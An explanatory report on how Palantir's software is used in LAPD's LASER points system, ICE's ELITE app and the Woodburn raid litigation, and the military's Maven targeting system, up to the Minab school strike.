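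The investigator made the list by choosing the plate, databases, circles and hours, and Gotham did not score anyone. A wider circle would have given her more names. If she mistakenly merges the records of a father and son who share a name and an address, the son's arrests will appear in the father's record, and the next officer who searches for the father will find them. A robber whose car no officer or camera recorded cannot appear on the list. Vice therefore overstates what plate readers can do when it says they can give a complete account of where someone has driven, because they show only where a camera caught the car.

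Brayne describes two real searches of this kind. After three thefts of copper wire, police drew a circle around each site, set the times, and asked for any plate that cameras had captured at all three. They found the car involved. In the other case, someone had dumped a body near a remote tourist attraction, and the plate reader there had recorded three cars in the right period, from Utah, New Mexico and Compton, a city in Los Angeles County. Police assumed the Compton car was the most likely. Its registered owner appeared in a gang database as a member of a group at war with the victim's, and police used that to get a search warrant and made an arrest. The software had narrowed the traffic to three plates, and a detective chose among them on a hunch. The hunch was sensible, but it meant that police decided which driver to scrutinize by where the drivers came from.

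An investigator can also start a search without a name or license plate. The Object Explorer opens on everything in the system, which in the guide's example includes 1,346,598 person records, and each double-click on a bar narrows the set. According to BuzzFeed News, which obtained the department's training manuals, officers learned to search by race, gender, gang, tattoos, scars, friends or family. One sample query was for a white man in the Peckerwood gang with a skull tattoo. Such a search returns everyone whose record matches the description, so its results depend on how accurately officers recorded details such as tattoos and gang names.

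### Alerts and access controls

Users can save a search and have Gotham notify them when a new record matches it. Palantir advertised this to police in 2013 as a way to keep looking for something while working on other targets. Brayne found officers receiving such alerts on their phones, for example when a court issued a new warrant inside an area they had marked on a map. One captain imagined an alert for anything that combined medical marijuana, a robbery and a six-foot black man. He liked "throwing the net out there" while he did other work. A detective who gets such an alert still has to judge whether two robberies by men of that description are related.

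Administrators decide which users may see which records. In 2013 Palantir called its security model the most fine-grained on the market, but police in Long Beach, south of Los Angeles, had trouble with it. According to emails quoted in a press report on MacSurfer, an investigator named DeBrabander complained to Palantir that officers outside a confidential group could see a sensitive case. Two weeks later he asked the gang unit, which was not in the group, to search for a licence plate, and they found it in the text of the report he was trying to protect. Four months later other officers could still see the case.

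### Which parts are machine learning

The investigator's session involved only search, counting and data integration. Gotham can follow a link, draw a circle on a map and repeat a saved query without using a trained model or predicting anything.

Palantir added more automation around 2019 with a module called Ava. Beiermeister told Gourley that Ava finds connections across a customer's data, including complex patterns of behaviour across millions of data points, and sends them to people for review. She described this as AI but did not explain whether Ava learned the patterns from examples or followed written rules. Either way, an Ava user receives unrequested suggestions and has to decide whether they mean anything, whereas the investigator above asked a question and got records back. Ava is much closer to a review queue, so the base rate matters far more.

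Palantir introduced large language models in April 2023 with its Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP. Rumage writes in *Inside Palantir* that customers use it to build applications, automate actions and develop AI agents, with controls that mask sensitive data and keep a record for auditors. Rumage also describes a Palantir video about a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan, in which an AI model detects unusual naval activity, analysts call up more satellite images, and Gotham lists several responses with the benefits and risks of each. Rumage gives no comparable example from policing. For the investigator with the silver car, a language model could plausibly turn a question in plain English into a search and summarise the 60 records. That would save her an hour, but she might then merge the records without reading them and fail to notice the father and the son.

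### The points system

Operation LASER was older and much simpler than any of this. The name stands for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, and its designers compared it to laser surgery that removes tumours. The police department developed it with the consultancy Justice & Security Strategies, using about $900,000 in federal grants. It began in September 2011 in Newton, one of the city's 21 police areas, and had reached 16 areas by late 2018. One half of the programme sent patrols to violent blocks, while the other, the Chronic Offender Program, picked out individuals.

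*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, describes the official procedure. Analysts in each area read the day's arrest reports, investigative reports and field interview cards, which officers filled in when they stopped or talked to someone. The analysts looked for violence or guns in these records and chose people for a "work-up", in which they examined each person's history in Palantir and other systems and added up points.

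| Criterion | Points from 2011 | Points from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 for each gun incident in the last two years |
| Violent crime | 5 for any on the record | 5 for each arrest in the last two years |
| "Quality police contact" | 1 for each in the last two years | 1 for each in the last two years |

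This is a rule-based score that anyone could work out on paper. Gotham's role was to gather the records and produce a Chronic Offender Bulletin with the person's photograph, address, cars, arrests and recent contacts with the police. The 12 people with the most points went on the area's list once its commanding officer approved them, and from 2017 another five to ten were listed as back-ups.

Because the lists used top-k selection, taking the 12 highest-ranked people in each area, police in a quiet area had to name as many chronic offenders as police in a violent one. The instructions did not define a violent crime, or specify how to establish that someone belonged to a gang or how to handle arrests that never led to a conviction.

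### How stops added points

The last row of the table made the score depend on what the police themselves did. Contacts expire after 24 months, so a person's score settles at

score = F + 24r

where F is the points from gang membership, parole, guns and violence, and r is the number of recorded contacts per month.

Suppose Adam and Ben each have 10 fixed points and officers record a contact with each of them every four months. Both scores settle at 10 + 6 = 16, and a person needs 18 points to be in the area's top 12. One month officers happen to stop Adam twice more, once for jaywalking and once for turning without a signal, and he goes on the list. Officers now recognize him from the bulletin and record a contact with him every month. Two years later Adam has 10 + 24 = 34 points and Ben still has 16, although neither has committed anything more serious than minor traffic violations. The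 points from the two stops that put Adam on the list have expired by then, but he will stay on it unless his contacts fall below one every three months.

During her fieldwork, Brayne asked an officer why he stopped people with high scores. He gave jaywalking one day and a missing turn signal the next as examples, adding, "So that's two points". Another officer said that the department needed something to separate "the worst of the worst", and that contact points showed why it was important to fill in a card every day rather than every two weeks. The officers understood that stops raised scores, and at least one saw this as a reason to record more of them.

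Department staff gave the inspector general a narrower definition of a "quality" contact, one where the card showed that a gun had been involved. That would exclude jaywalking and make the loop far weaker, but none of the written instructions contained this definition. Several people on the lists had between 20 and 45 contact points. It is hard to believe that police met the same person in 20 gun incidents within two years and still left him free, so Brayne's officers probably describe the practice more accurately.

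It is less clear how strong the loop was in practice. Of the 255 people whose points the database broke down by category, most had fewer than five points from contacts, though for nearly half, contacts counted for at least as much as gang membership. It is also unknown how much being on the list increased a person's stops. The database did not record when anyone joined or left a list, so nobody can now compare listed people with the back-ups, who had scored only slightly lower. That comparison could have shown whether police stopped the 12th person on a list more often than the 13th.

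### How officers used the lists

The standard bulletin stated that the person was not wanted, and that without further specific facts its contents could not justify a stop or an arrest. In The Appeal's *The LAPD has a new surveillance formula powered by Palantir*, Brayne said that officers were keenly aware of this. They called the bulletins a source of "situational awareness". Deputy Chief Kato gave WOSU (2018) the official position, which was that officers who see a chronic offender should pay attention to what he is doing and stop him if they have a lawful reason.

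Requiring a lawful reason for a stop restricts officers little, because almost anyone who walks or drives around a city will soon give them one. Officers could also start a "consensual" conversation, which needs no legal grounds, and fill in a card from the person's answers. Brayne also heard of undercover teams that watched the highest scorers every day, partly to catch them committing a crime and partly to show them that the police knew who they were. The Intercept (2018) reported that officers sent letters to people on the lists and were encouraged to knock on their doors.

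Some of the department's own documents undermined the warning on the bulletin. One said officers could stop chronic offenders, interview them and let them go, and added that "in many situations" such stops should be constitutional and legal. The inspector general pointed out that stops should be constitutional and legal in all situations. Bulletins in one area told officers to stop the person, and later versions told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

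Officers told Brayne that the department had adopted the points system partly for legal protection. Federal rules restrict the targeting of individuals, and one officer said they had not wanted to seem to be building a list of gang associates. One captain called such methods "just math". The arithmetic was neutral, but it added up arrests, gang labels and stops that all began with an officer's decision.

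### The 2019 audit

The inspector general found 637 people in the programme's database, 234 of them active. The figures fit poorly with the aim of targeting the most violent offenders:

- 112 people had no points at all, apparently because some areas took names from detectives or patrol officers and never scored them.
- Among the 255 with a breakdown by category, 44% had either one arrest for violent crime or none. The audit's charts show 34 people with none.
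- About half of the 255 had no gun-related arrest.

Some of the people in the 44% may have had worse histories than the figure suggests. The auditors calculated arrests by dividing a person's violence points by five, and the original rule capped those points at five, so anyone scored under it would show at most one arrest however long their record. The 2017 rule ignored arrests more than two years old. These rules do not so easily explain the 112 people who had no points.

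Visits to eight areas showed how people got onto the lists. Five areas chose people on informal referrals from officers, and three of those worked out the points afterwards so that they could enter the person in the database. Two areas did not use points at all. Three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. In the areas that relied on referrals, officers picked the people and the score filtered nothing, though analysts sometimes added points that made the choice look calculated. Nobody had to document the officers' reasons.

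The area commander was the formal reviewer and approved the list. The audit gives no figure for how often commanders removed a name, but they evidently approved lists that included people with no points and no violent arrests.

The audit also found less police activity than critics had feared. Nearly 30% of the people in the database had no entries describing follow-up. About a fifth of the 2,250 entries recorded attempts to find someone or check on their parole, and in 70% of those the officers could not find the person. Another 34% recorded arrests and 14% recorded stops, but the auditors usually could not tell whether the programme had caused them. They linked one complaint and one use of force to the programme.

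The auditors compared the racial makeup of the active list with that of arrests for serious violent crime from 2012 to 2018. The list was 53% Hispanic, 31% black and 15% white, and the arrests were 49% Hispanic, 34% black and 12% white. This suggests that the programme did not add much racial skew beyond what was already in the arrest figures. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition argued, according to Courthouse News, that the underlying data came from racial profiling. The comparison cannot rule this out, because arrests depend partly on where police patrol and so are not an independent check on patrols.

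Evidence that the programme reduced crime was weak. Justice & Security Strategies reported that homicides in Newton fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, the first full year. But the consultancy was evaluating a programme it had designed, and no outsider had repeated the evaluation by the time of Brayne's article. The patrols and the lists also started together, so even a real fall would not show that the lists had helped.

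The department had already suspended the lists in August 2018, after a heated public meeting in July. It told the auditors that it had offered LASER to the areas as part of a toolkit, which many had adapted to their own needs. It proposed a new version that would consider only people with a history of serious violent crime, drop the points for gangs and contacts, abolish the quota of 12, and let people find out that they were on a list and appeal. In April 2019 the police chief, Michel Moore, announced changes in a memo to the Police Commission (Associated Press, 2019). Government Technology quotes his promise that the department would not use programmes that fail to produce results. The department ended LASER that month.

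### What an action log can and cannot establish

Palantir has long responded to concerns about abuse by pointing to the records Gotham keeps of how it is used. In a 2013 description, the company said that the system tracks every change to every piece of data, along with the analyst and the source, so that anyone who doubts a link can see who made it and why. Rumage reports that customers can also see who opened the data and what they did with it. A paper hosted by Microsoft says that Palantir's Foundry software also records when a user made a decision and which version of the data the decision was based on.

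Such a log can show that an officer looked up a former partner, or which analyst merged the father's record with the son's and every search that relied on the mistake. It can also show that a review never took place, for instance if a commander approved 12 names without opening any files.

A log is much weaker evidence that a decision was right. The purpose field in the person search accepts a suspect's name, so an officer can search for John Smith and give "John Smith" as the reason. The plate-reader search is somewhat better, because the guide asks for a report or case number, which a supervisor can check. But even a perfect entry, showing when an analyst added five points for gang membership and which card the analyst relied on, does not establish that the man was in a gang. To check that, someone has to go back to the officer who wrote the card, or to the man.

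LASER's database had no field for why a person was on the list, and the inspector general recommended adding one. Bulletins were separate documents, and no rule required anyone to keep them. The department could not supply a bulletin for 42 of the 101 people the auditors picked for closer study. Gotham may well have recorded every click made in preparing those bulletins, but the auditors still could not see what patrol officers had read.

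Accurate location data can also mislead. Gotham's dashboard added up the time that police cars spent in LASER's violent blocks, which came to 138,498 hours in 2018. Up to about a third of that apparently came from cars parked at police stations inside the zones, which most people would not count as patrolling.

Records of searches can become evidence against the person searched for. A detective told Brayne that one national database shows how many times other officers have looked up a name, and that people who do nothing wrong are not looked up very often. "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught," he said. By that reasoning, each search for an innocent person makes that person look more suspicious to the next officer who checks.

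The people on the lists could have corrected some of the errors, since they know better than any analyst whether they have belonged to a gang. But four of the eight areas the auditors visited sent no letters, and the department did not publish the names. Kato told WOSU that he would tell anyone who walked into a station and asked, but this helps only people who already suspect they are on a list.

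## US immigration enforcement and the ELITE app

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports immigrants, uses a Palantir app called ELITE to decide whom to look for and where. ELITE gives points to addresses, whereas the Los Angeles police gave them to people. Officers have to establish by other means whether they may arrest anyone who lives at an address.

Palantir used to supply ICE mainly with case-management software for criminal investigators. Under the second Trump administration, the company began building tools for deportation, and ICE began using ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) in June 2025. Much of what the public knows about the app comes from a leaked user guide, which 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described in January 2026, and from officers' testimony in an Oregon lawsuit.

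### The map and the dossier

An officer using ELITE starts with a map on which pins mark people ICE may want to detain. She can filter them under headings such as "Bios & IDs", "Location", "Operations" and "Criminality", then pick people one at a time or draw a shape to bring up everyone whose listed home is inside it. A similar search in Gotham, using a circle on the map, returned cars that had driven past. In ELITE, officers can also look up as many as 50 people at once by name or immigration file number.

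When an officer selects a person, ELITE opens a dossier with the person's name, photograph, date of birth, file number and full address. Beside the address, it shows which agency or company supplied it and an "address confidence score" out of 100. The officer builds a list of targets, supervisors approve the selections, and a team goes out to make arrests.

The guide names the Department of Health and Human Services, US Citizenship and Immigration Services, and a source called CLEAR as sources of the addresses. CLEAR is probably the commercial database of that name sold by Thomson Reuters. Fortune (2026) reports that the health data include records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. These records are useful for finding people because patients have good reason to keep their address up to date with an insurer. ELITE also draws on ICE's own enforcement database,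 and according to the guide it is "integrating new data sources".

Unlike ELITE's other filters, "Special Operations" shows groups of people whom ICE's leadership has chosen in advance, so leadership has done much of the narrowing before any officer opens the map. Officers are to use this filter only when leadership tells them to. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of the guide, they may need to turn off ELITE's normal safeguards during these operations.

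The map draws on a very large pool of people. 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones* reports that a senior ICE official told a trade fair in Phoenix that Palantir's systems in effect put a list of 20 million people on officers' phones. Stephen Miller, the president's homeland security adviser, has said the administration's target is 3,000 arrests a day. At that rate ICE would need about 18 years to work through the list, so for most people on it, the order in which officers look for them matters more than whether they are on it.

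### What the score measures

The guide gives two example scores, 98.95 and 77.25. ELITE bases the score on where the address came from and how recent it is, so the score estimates whether the person still lives there. It does not show whether ICE may arrest that person, and the guide tells officers to "confirm removability prior to action". A naturalised citizen who renewed her health insurance last week could score higher than a man with a final deportation order who moved out of his listed address two years ago.

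Officers seem to read the score as a probability. One officer, called JB in court records, testified about a pin where the likelihood of someone living at the house was "like 10 percent". If that reading is right, about 77 of every 100 people with a score of 77 live at the address shown. ICE pays private investigators and bounty hunters to verify addresses, so it may well have the data to check this. But *From Records to Raids*, a legal analysis by Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), lists ELITE's accuracy as still missing from the public record, along with its exact data sources and how ICE trains officers to use it.

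Even with a perfectly calibrated score, an officer could answer only the first of the questions they face. Under US law, an immigration officer may arrest someone without a warrant only if the officer has reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and will probably escape before the officer can get one.

| What the officer needs to know | What ELITE is known to offer |
|---|---|
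| Does this person live here now? | The address confidence score |
| May ICE deport this person? | Records that the officer has to check |
| Is the person in front of me the one in the dossier? | A photograph |
| Will this person probably escape before I can get a warrant? | Nothing |

### Sorting the public's tips

ICE also uses Palantir software for a more conventional review queue, the tips that the public sends through its website. According to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the AI inventory of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, a commercial language model has handled these tips since May 2025. The model writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever its original language, and recommends a case category from a fixed list. Analysts then review the details.

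DHS expects this to help staff act faster on tips in urgent categories. Nothing in the entry suggests that the model discards tips, but it can delay them. If it files a report of a kidnapping as a paperwork offence, that report has to wait behind every tip marked urgent. The summary may also affect how an analyst reads the rest of the tip. Suppose a tip accuses a man of smuggling and mentions in passing that the sender is his former wife and wants custody of their children. A summary that keeps only the smuggling makes the tip look stronger than it is. An analyst who reads the whole tip will catch this, but some may not read it all because the summary is meant to save time. The entry gives no error rate for the summaries or the categories.

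### The "principal basis" test

US agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, and the White House budget office sets the rules for the riskier ones. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, a use is "high-impact" when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Certain kinds of use, including many in law enforcement, are presumed to be high-impact, but agency officials can decide that a particular use is not.

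An agency must meet minimum risk-management standards for any high-impact use. These include testing before deployment, assessing the likely effects, independent review, monitoring for harm, a fail-safe, and a way for affected people to appeal. The rules required agencies to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the standards by April 2026. None of these extra duties apply if officials decide that a use falls outside the definition of high-impact.

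DHS's 2025 inventory lists 51 active uses as high-impact and 46, including ELITE, as presumed high-impact but "determined not high-impact". The inventory entry *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes a language model that extracts addresses from rap sheets and warrants, where they often appear in messy text, and puts them in a standard form. DHS argues that the output is limited to "normalized address data", that officers review and validate it before acting, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation. It concludes that the AI is not a principal basis for anything with significant effects on individuals.

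The inventory entry may describe the language model accurately. Copying addresses from warrants is clerical work, and doing it well could prevent officers from visiting a family while looking for the previous tenant. But the entry does not mention the map, the confidence score or the drawn shapes, which, like Gotham's map searches, may not count as AI. Feng and Stanley (2026), in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union, object that the inventory appears to considerably understate the product's scope and power. The two descriptions are compatible if DHS assessed one component and its critics are describing the whole app. However, the inventory lists that component under the app's name, so a reader could easily conclude that DHS had assessed the whole app.

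The entry is also inconsistent about the output. Under "System Outputs", DHS describes "enriched leads", which are more than addresses. Officers sort these leads by whether they are worth pursuing and share them between offices.

It is also unclear which decision the test applies to. An officer who arrests someone on the street relies on what she sees and hears, so ELITE may well not be a principal basis for the arrest. But it could still be the principal basis for sending her team to that street. The definition quoted by FedScoop does not specify whether choosing a neighbourhood counts as an action with a significant effect on rights. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called the definition "a pretty high definitional bar".

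DHS's reliance on human review is also circular. DHS says the tool is not high-impact because officers check its output, but that classification means nobody has to test whether the checks work. Automation bias is common enough that an agency should have to show that its reviewers correct errors before it can exempt a tool because of their review.

Officers use the Mobile Fortify app to compare a face or fingerprints with government records. DHS classed it as high-impact even though an officer decides what to do with the match. ICE began using the app in May 2025. When DHS published the inventory in January 2026, the app still had no finished impact assessment, adequate fail-safe or appeal process, despite the stricter label.

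Other safeguards for ELITE have been weak. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published the app's legally required privacy assessment, and that some new employees could see restricted information in the app before passing background checks. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir's ELITE* reports that Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued ICE for records about its Palantir tools. In February 2026, New York City's comptroller, a trustee of pension funds that own Palantir shares, asked the company's board to commission an independent human-rights assessment of its DHS contracts.

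### The raid in Woodburn

On 30 October 2025, ICE officers arrested more than 30 farmworkers around Woodburn, a mostly Latino town in Oregon. One was a 45-year-old woman whom court papers call M-J-M-A-. Her lawyers went to court the same day. The case, *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*, became the first in which ICE officers are known to have described ELITE under oath. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered those involved in her arrest to testify in person at a hearing in early December.

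JB, a deportation officer in ICE's Fugitive Operations Unit, compared ELITE to Google Maps. He said it tells officers "how many people are living in this area" and how likely they are to be there. Officers would go to "a more dense population" and skip a house with a single low-probability pin. He also said the app gives a probability and that "there's no such thing as 100 percent".

Kasubhai set out more of the testimony in an opinion of 27 February 2026, which Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes in detail. The map plotted people with an "immigration nexus". The term could mean little more than an earlier dealing with the immigration authorities, and it could cover lawful immigrants who had since become citizens. One of ELITE's sources is the agency that handles citizenship applications, which makes the inclusion of citizens less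 surprising. According to the testimony, ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

The officers went to an apartment complex before dawn because of "intelligence" from ICE's Portland office. In a group chat, one of them called the place "target rich". Feng and Stanley, like Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues, connect that phrase with ELITE, but JB explained it differently, saying that officers had run the licence plates of randomly chosen cars there and found several whose owners had a criminal or immigration nexus.

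Then a man got into a white van. The officers ran its plate, concluded that the registered owner was on a target list, and followed the van without confirming who was driving. They stopped it, broke the driver's window and pulled M-J-M-A- out. An officer photographed her and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, which returned a "similar person". He was not sure the match was her, and a second search returned a different person. The government later suggested that the officers had suspected smuggling or trafficking, which Kasubhai called unfounded and a pretext.

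People made every decision in this sequence, several of them in response to software. The officers drove to a place that someone had picked for them, chose a van because of a database match and used a face search to try to identify the woman inside. Each step gave them a reason to take the next, but none established that they could lawfully arrest her.

### How a map can steer arrests

JB's preference for dense areas makes sense for a team that has to make a certain number of arrests. Another officer testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight a day. If the scores are probabilities, an officer can expect to find 0.95 listed people at a house with a single pin scored at 95, and 20 at an apartment complex with 40 pins scored at 50 each. She will choose the complex, although any one record there is as likely to be wrong as right.

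Suppose that a quarter of the listed people are citizens or others whom ICE may not deport, and that 200 adults live in the complex. About 15 of the 200 are both on the map and deportable, so an officer who stops the next adult to walk out has a 7.5% chance of stopping one of them. Some of the others may be deportable without being on the map. Adding up pins increases the number of arrests a team can expect, but the team knows less about each person it meets.

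The officer can still do her own part properly by asking questions, checking documents and letting most people go. Even then, the residents of the complex face questioning that the person in the house avoids. If officers also record up-to-date addresses for the people they meet, those pins may score higher next time, because recent data raises the score. That would be a milder version of the loop in Los Angeles, where stops added points that led to more stops. Whether it happens depends on what officers enter after an encounter, which is not public.

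Palantir may not have intended ELITE for this use. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026), a blog post fiercely critical of the app, quotes Palantir as warning that it is "not for mass prioritization of locations". If the quotation is accurate, JB described officers using ELITE in a way Palantir had advised against. A written warning does little to prevent this use when the app's map shows density and lets users draw a shape around a dense area.

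ELITE's effect on the Woodburn raid is harder to determine. JB suggested that officers had used it to generate leads for the raid. Kasubhai concluded that they had targeted Woodburn and similar towns because many farmworkers lived there, which officers could have known without the app. ELITE may have sent them to a complex they would otherwise have passed, or confirmed a choice they had already made. Nobody has published a comparison of operations with and without it.

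Supervisors' approval is a weak check on arrests in such a raid. In the guide, supervisors approve selected people, each with a name and a dossier. ICE calls people whom officers come across while looking for somebody else "collaterals", and no supervisor can have approved their arrests individually beforehand. Kasubhai wrote that abuses "spike" when ICE moves from specific targets to sweeps for collaterals, according to Dinan (2026) in the Washington Times. Supervisors still approve the list in such sweeps, but many of the people arrested are not on it.

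The number of Woodburn arrests that were lawful is also unknown. Immigration lawyers said they had been able to reach only five of the more than 30 people arrested (Bartholomew, 2025, *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful*). All five were released, and their detentions were declared unlawful. Those five may have had stronger cases than the rest, so their results don't show that every arrest was unlawful. This is the selective labels problem again, because a court examined only the arrests that a lawyer could bring to it.

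### What the injunction decided

Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction in a short order on 4 February 2026 and gave his full reasons on 27 February. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* summarises the terms. ICE may not make civil immigration arrests in Oregon without a warrant unless the arresting agent has first found probable cause to believe that the particular person is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. Every 30 days, the government must report on warrantless arrests and document their circumstances. The order protects a class of people whom ICE has arrested since 28 September 2025, or will arrest, without a warrant or an individual assessment of escape risk.

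The judge found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove a pattern of arrests without the assessment, and that the pattern amounted to an unlawful agency policy. A preliminary injunction lasts only while the case continues, so this was not a final judgment. Judges in Colorado and Washington, D.C. have issued similar orders.

The injunction does not restrict ELITE. Kasubhai warned that the underlying data could be wrong and could direct officers to people who were lawfully in the country, but ICE may keep using the app, including its health records and scores. He did not decide whether a dense cluster of pins can justify stopping someone. Even a brief detention requires reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that the officer can explain to a court, and Biometric Update notes that targeting whole neighbourhoods is in tension with this requirement.

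Still, the ruling weakens the legal value of ELITE's output. Reason (2026) lists a person's ties to the community, including family and work, among the factors an officer should weigh in judging the risk of escape. A high address score suggests that someone has a settled home where ICE can find them later, so it is, if anything, evidence against the need to arrest them immediately without a warrant.

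The injunction therefore has little effect on the procedure in the guide. Immigration warrants are administrative, so an immigration official can sign one without going to a judge. When a supervisor approves a named target the day before an operation, ICE has the time and most of the information it needs to issue a warrant. The injunction matters far more when officers use the map to choose a place and then arrest whoever comes out.

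The government disputed the ruling, and ICE denied having a pattern or practice of unlawful warrantless arrests. Dinan reports that the administration has also argued that people in the country illegally are in general flight risks because of their status. If courts accepted that argument, the individual assessment would become a formality, since every deportable person would count as a flight risk. Government lawyers added that Todd Lyons, ICE's acting director, had settled the matter in a memo of 28 January 2026, which instructed agents to assess and document the likelihood of escape before every warrantless arrest. Kasubhai replied that the memo did not match what he had heard about events on the street. Carnahan, writing for Fox News, notes that a government lawyer apologised to one 56-year-old man for how he was treated.

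On 6 April 2026 the government appealed the injunction and the class certification to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. The injunction depends heavily on officers' own accounts, because the district court can judge an officer's assessment of escape risk only from what the officer recorded. In September 2026 the district court held a two-day hearing on whether ICE had violated the injunction. According to OPB's *Federal judge to decide if ICE violated court order over warrantless arrests* (2026), an ICE officer testified there that he had written false information in one arrest report.

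## The Maven Smart System and the strike on a school in Minab

The US military uses the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform, to find targets, match them with weapons and order strikes. An immigration officer with a wrong address can still ask questions at the door and leave, but a missile strike cannot be undone, so people have to catch any mistake while they are reviewing the list of targets.

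The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast with a journalist who has written a book about the programme, gives the example of five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Satellites produced even more imagery. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

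Google worked on the project first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Palantir built the Maven Smart System on top of Gotham, the software that Los Angeles police used.

### From sensor data to a strike

Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and documents, and shows them on one map. In 2024 Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to it. Before Maven, analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, told an interviewer that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

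Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in pictures, scan the images and video and draw a labelled yellow box around anything that may be a target. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. If the label correctly identifies a truck, for example, the analyst still has to find out whose truck it is.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data first published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Its models have probably improved since then. The figures don't distinguish between objects that Maven mislabelled, which an analyst can correct, and objects it missed.

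Once an analyst has confirmed a target, Maven ranks the aircraft, ships and other forces that could hit it. A user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, choose one, order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that the software proposes munitions and directions of attack. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has said this process used to take eight or nine separate systems.

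Large language models, added later, let users ask questions in plain English, summarise documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. Palantir used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, for this. Accounts differ on whether Claude chose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day of the Iran war. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as an add-on that makes the system easier to operate and does not directly recommend targets. Manson likewise says that language models speed up the steps around a strike but do not find targets by computer vision. Her account and Defense One's fit the published descriptions of Maven better. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in early 2026 over limits on how the military could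 use Claude. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had switched to other models by October.

Computer vision is most useful for targets that move or that nobody knew about. The military usually picks fixed sites such as naval bases years in advance, from a database that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* explains that each site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. Officers nominate a site, lawyers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Maven is also used in this process. The Post reports that it suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance as the US planned for war with Iran.

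Human validation therefore means two different things. An analyst who confirms a yellow box checks what a picture shows, while a commander who approves a fixed site relies mostly on what the database records about a building. Careful checking of yellow boxes does not correct a wrong database entry.

### The reported gains

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from military exercises. CSIS quotes an assessment of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024, which found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people used in the 2003 Iraq war. The assessment compares an exercise with a real war, and CSIS gives no error rate for either cell. CSIS still concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

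The other figure comes from the war that the US and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command reported that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. An unnamed official told Manson that language models had since made targeting another five times faster.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the total after one month at 13,000 targets. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington that the list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

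### What is established about Minab

On the morning of 28 February, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official Iranian toll from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils. Many early reports give a toll of 175, which came from Iranian state media.

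Public evidence strongly suggests that the US carried out the strike. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school the same day, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show that a fence separated the two by 2016, and that the school had its own entrances, blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt.

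The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Associated Press (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school had been hit.

### What anonymous officials say went wrong

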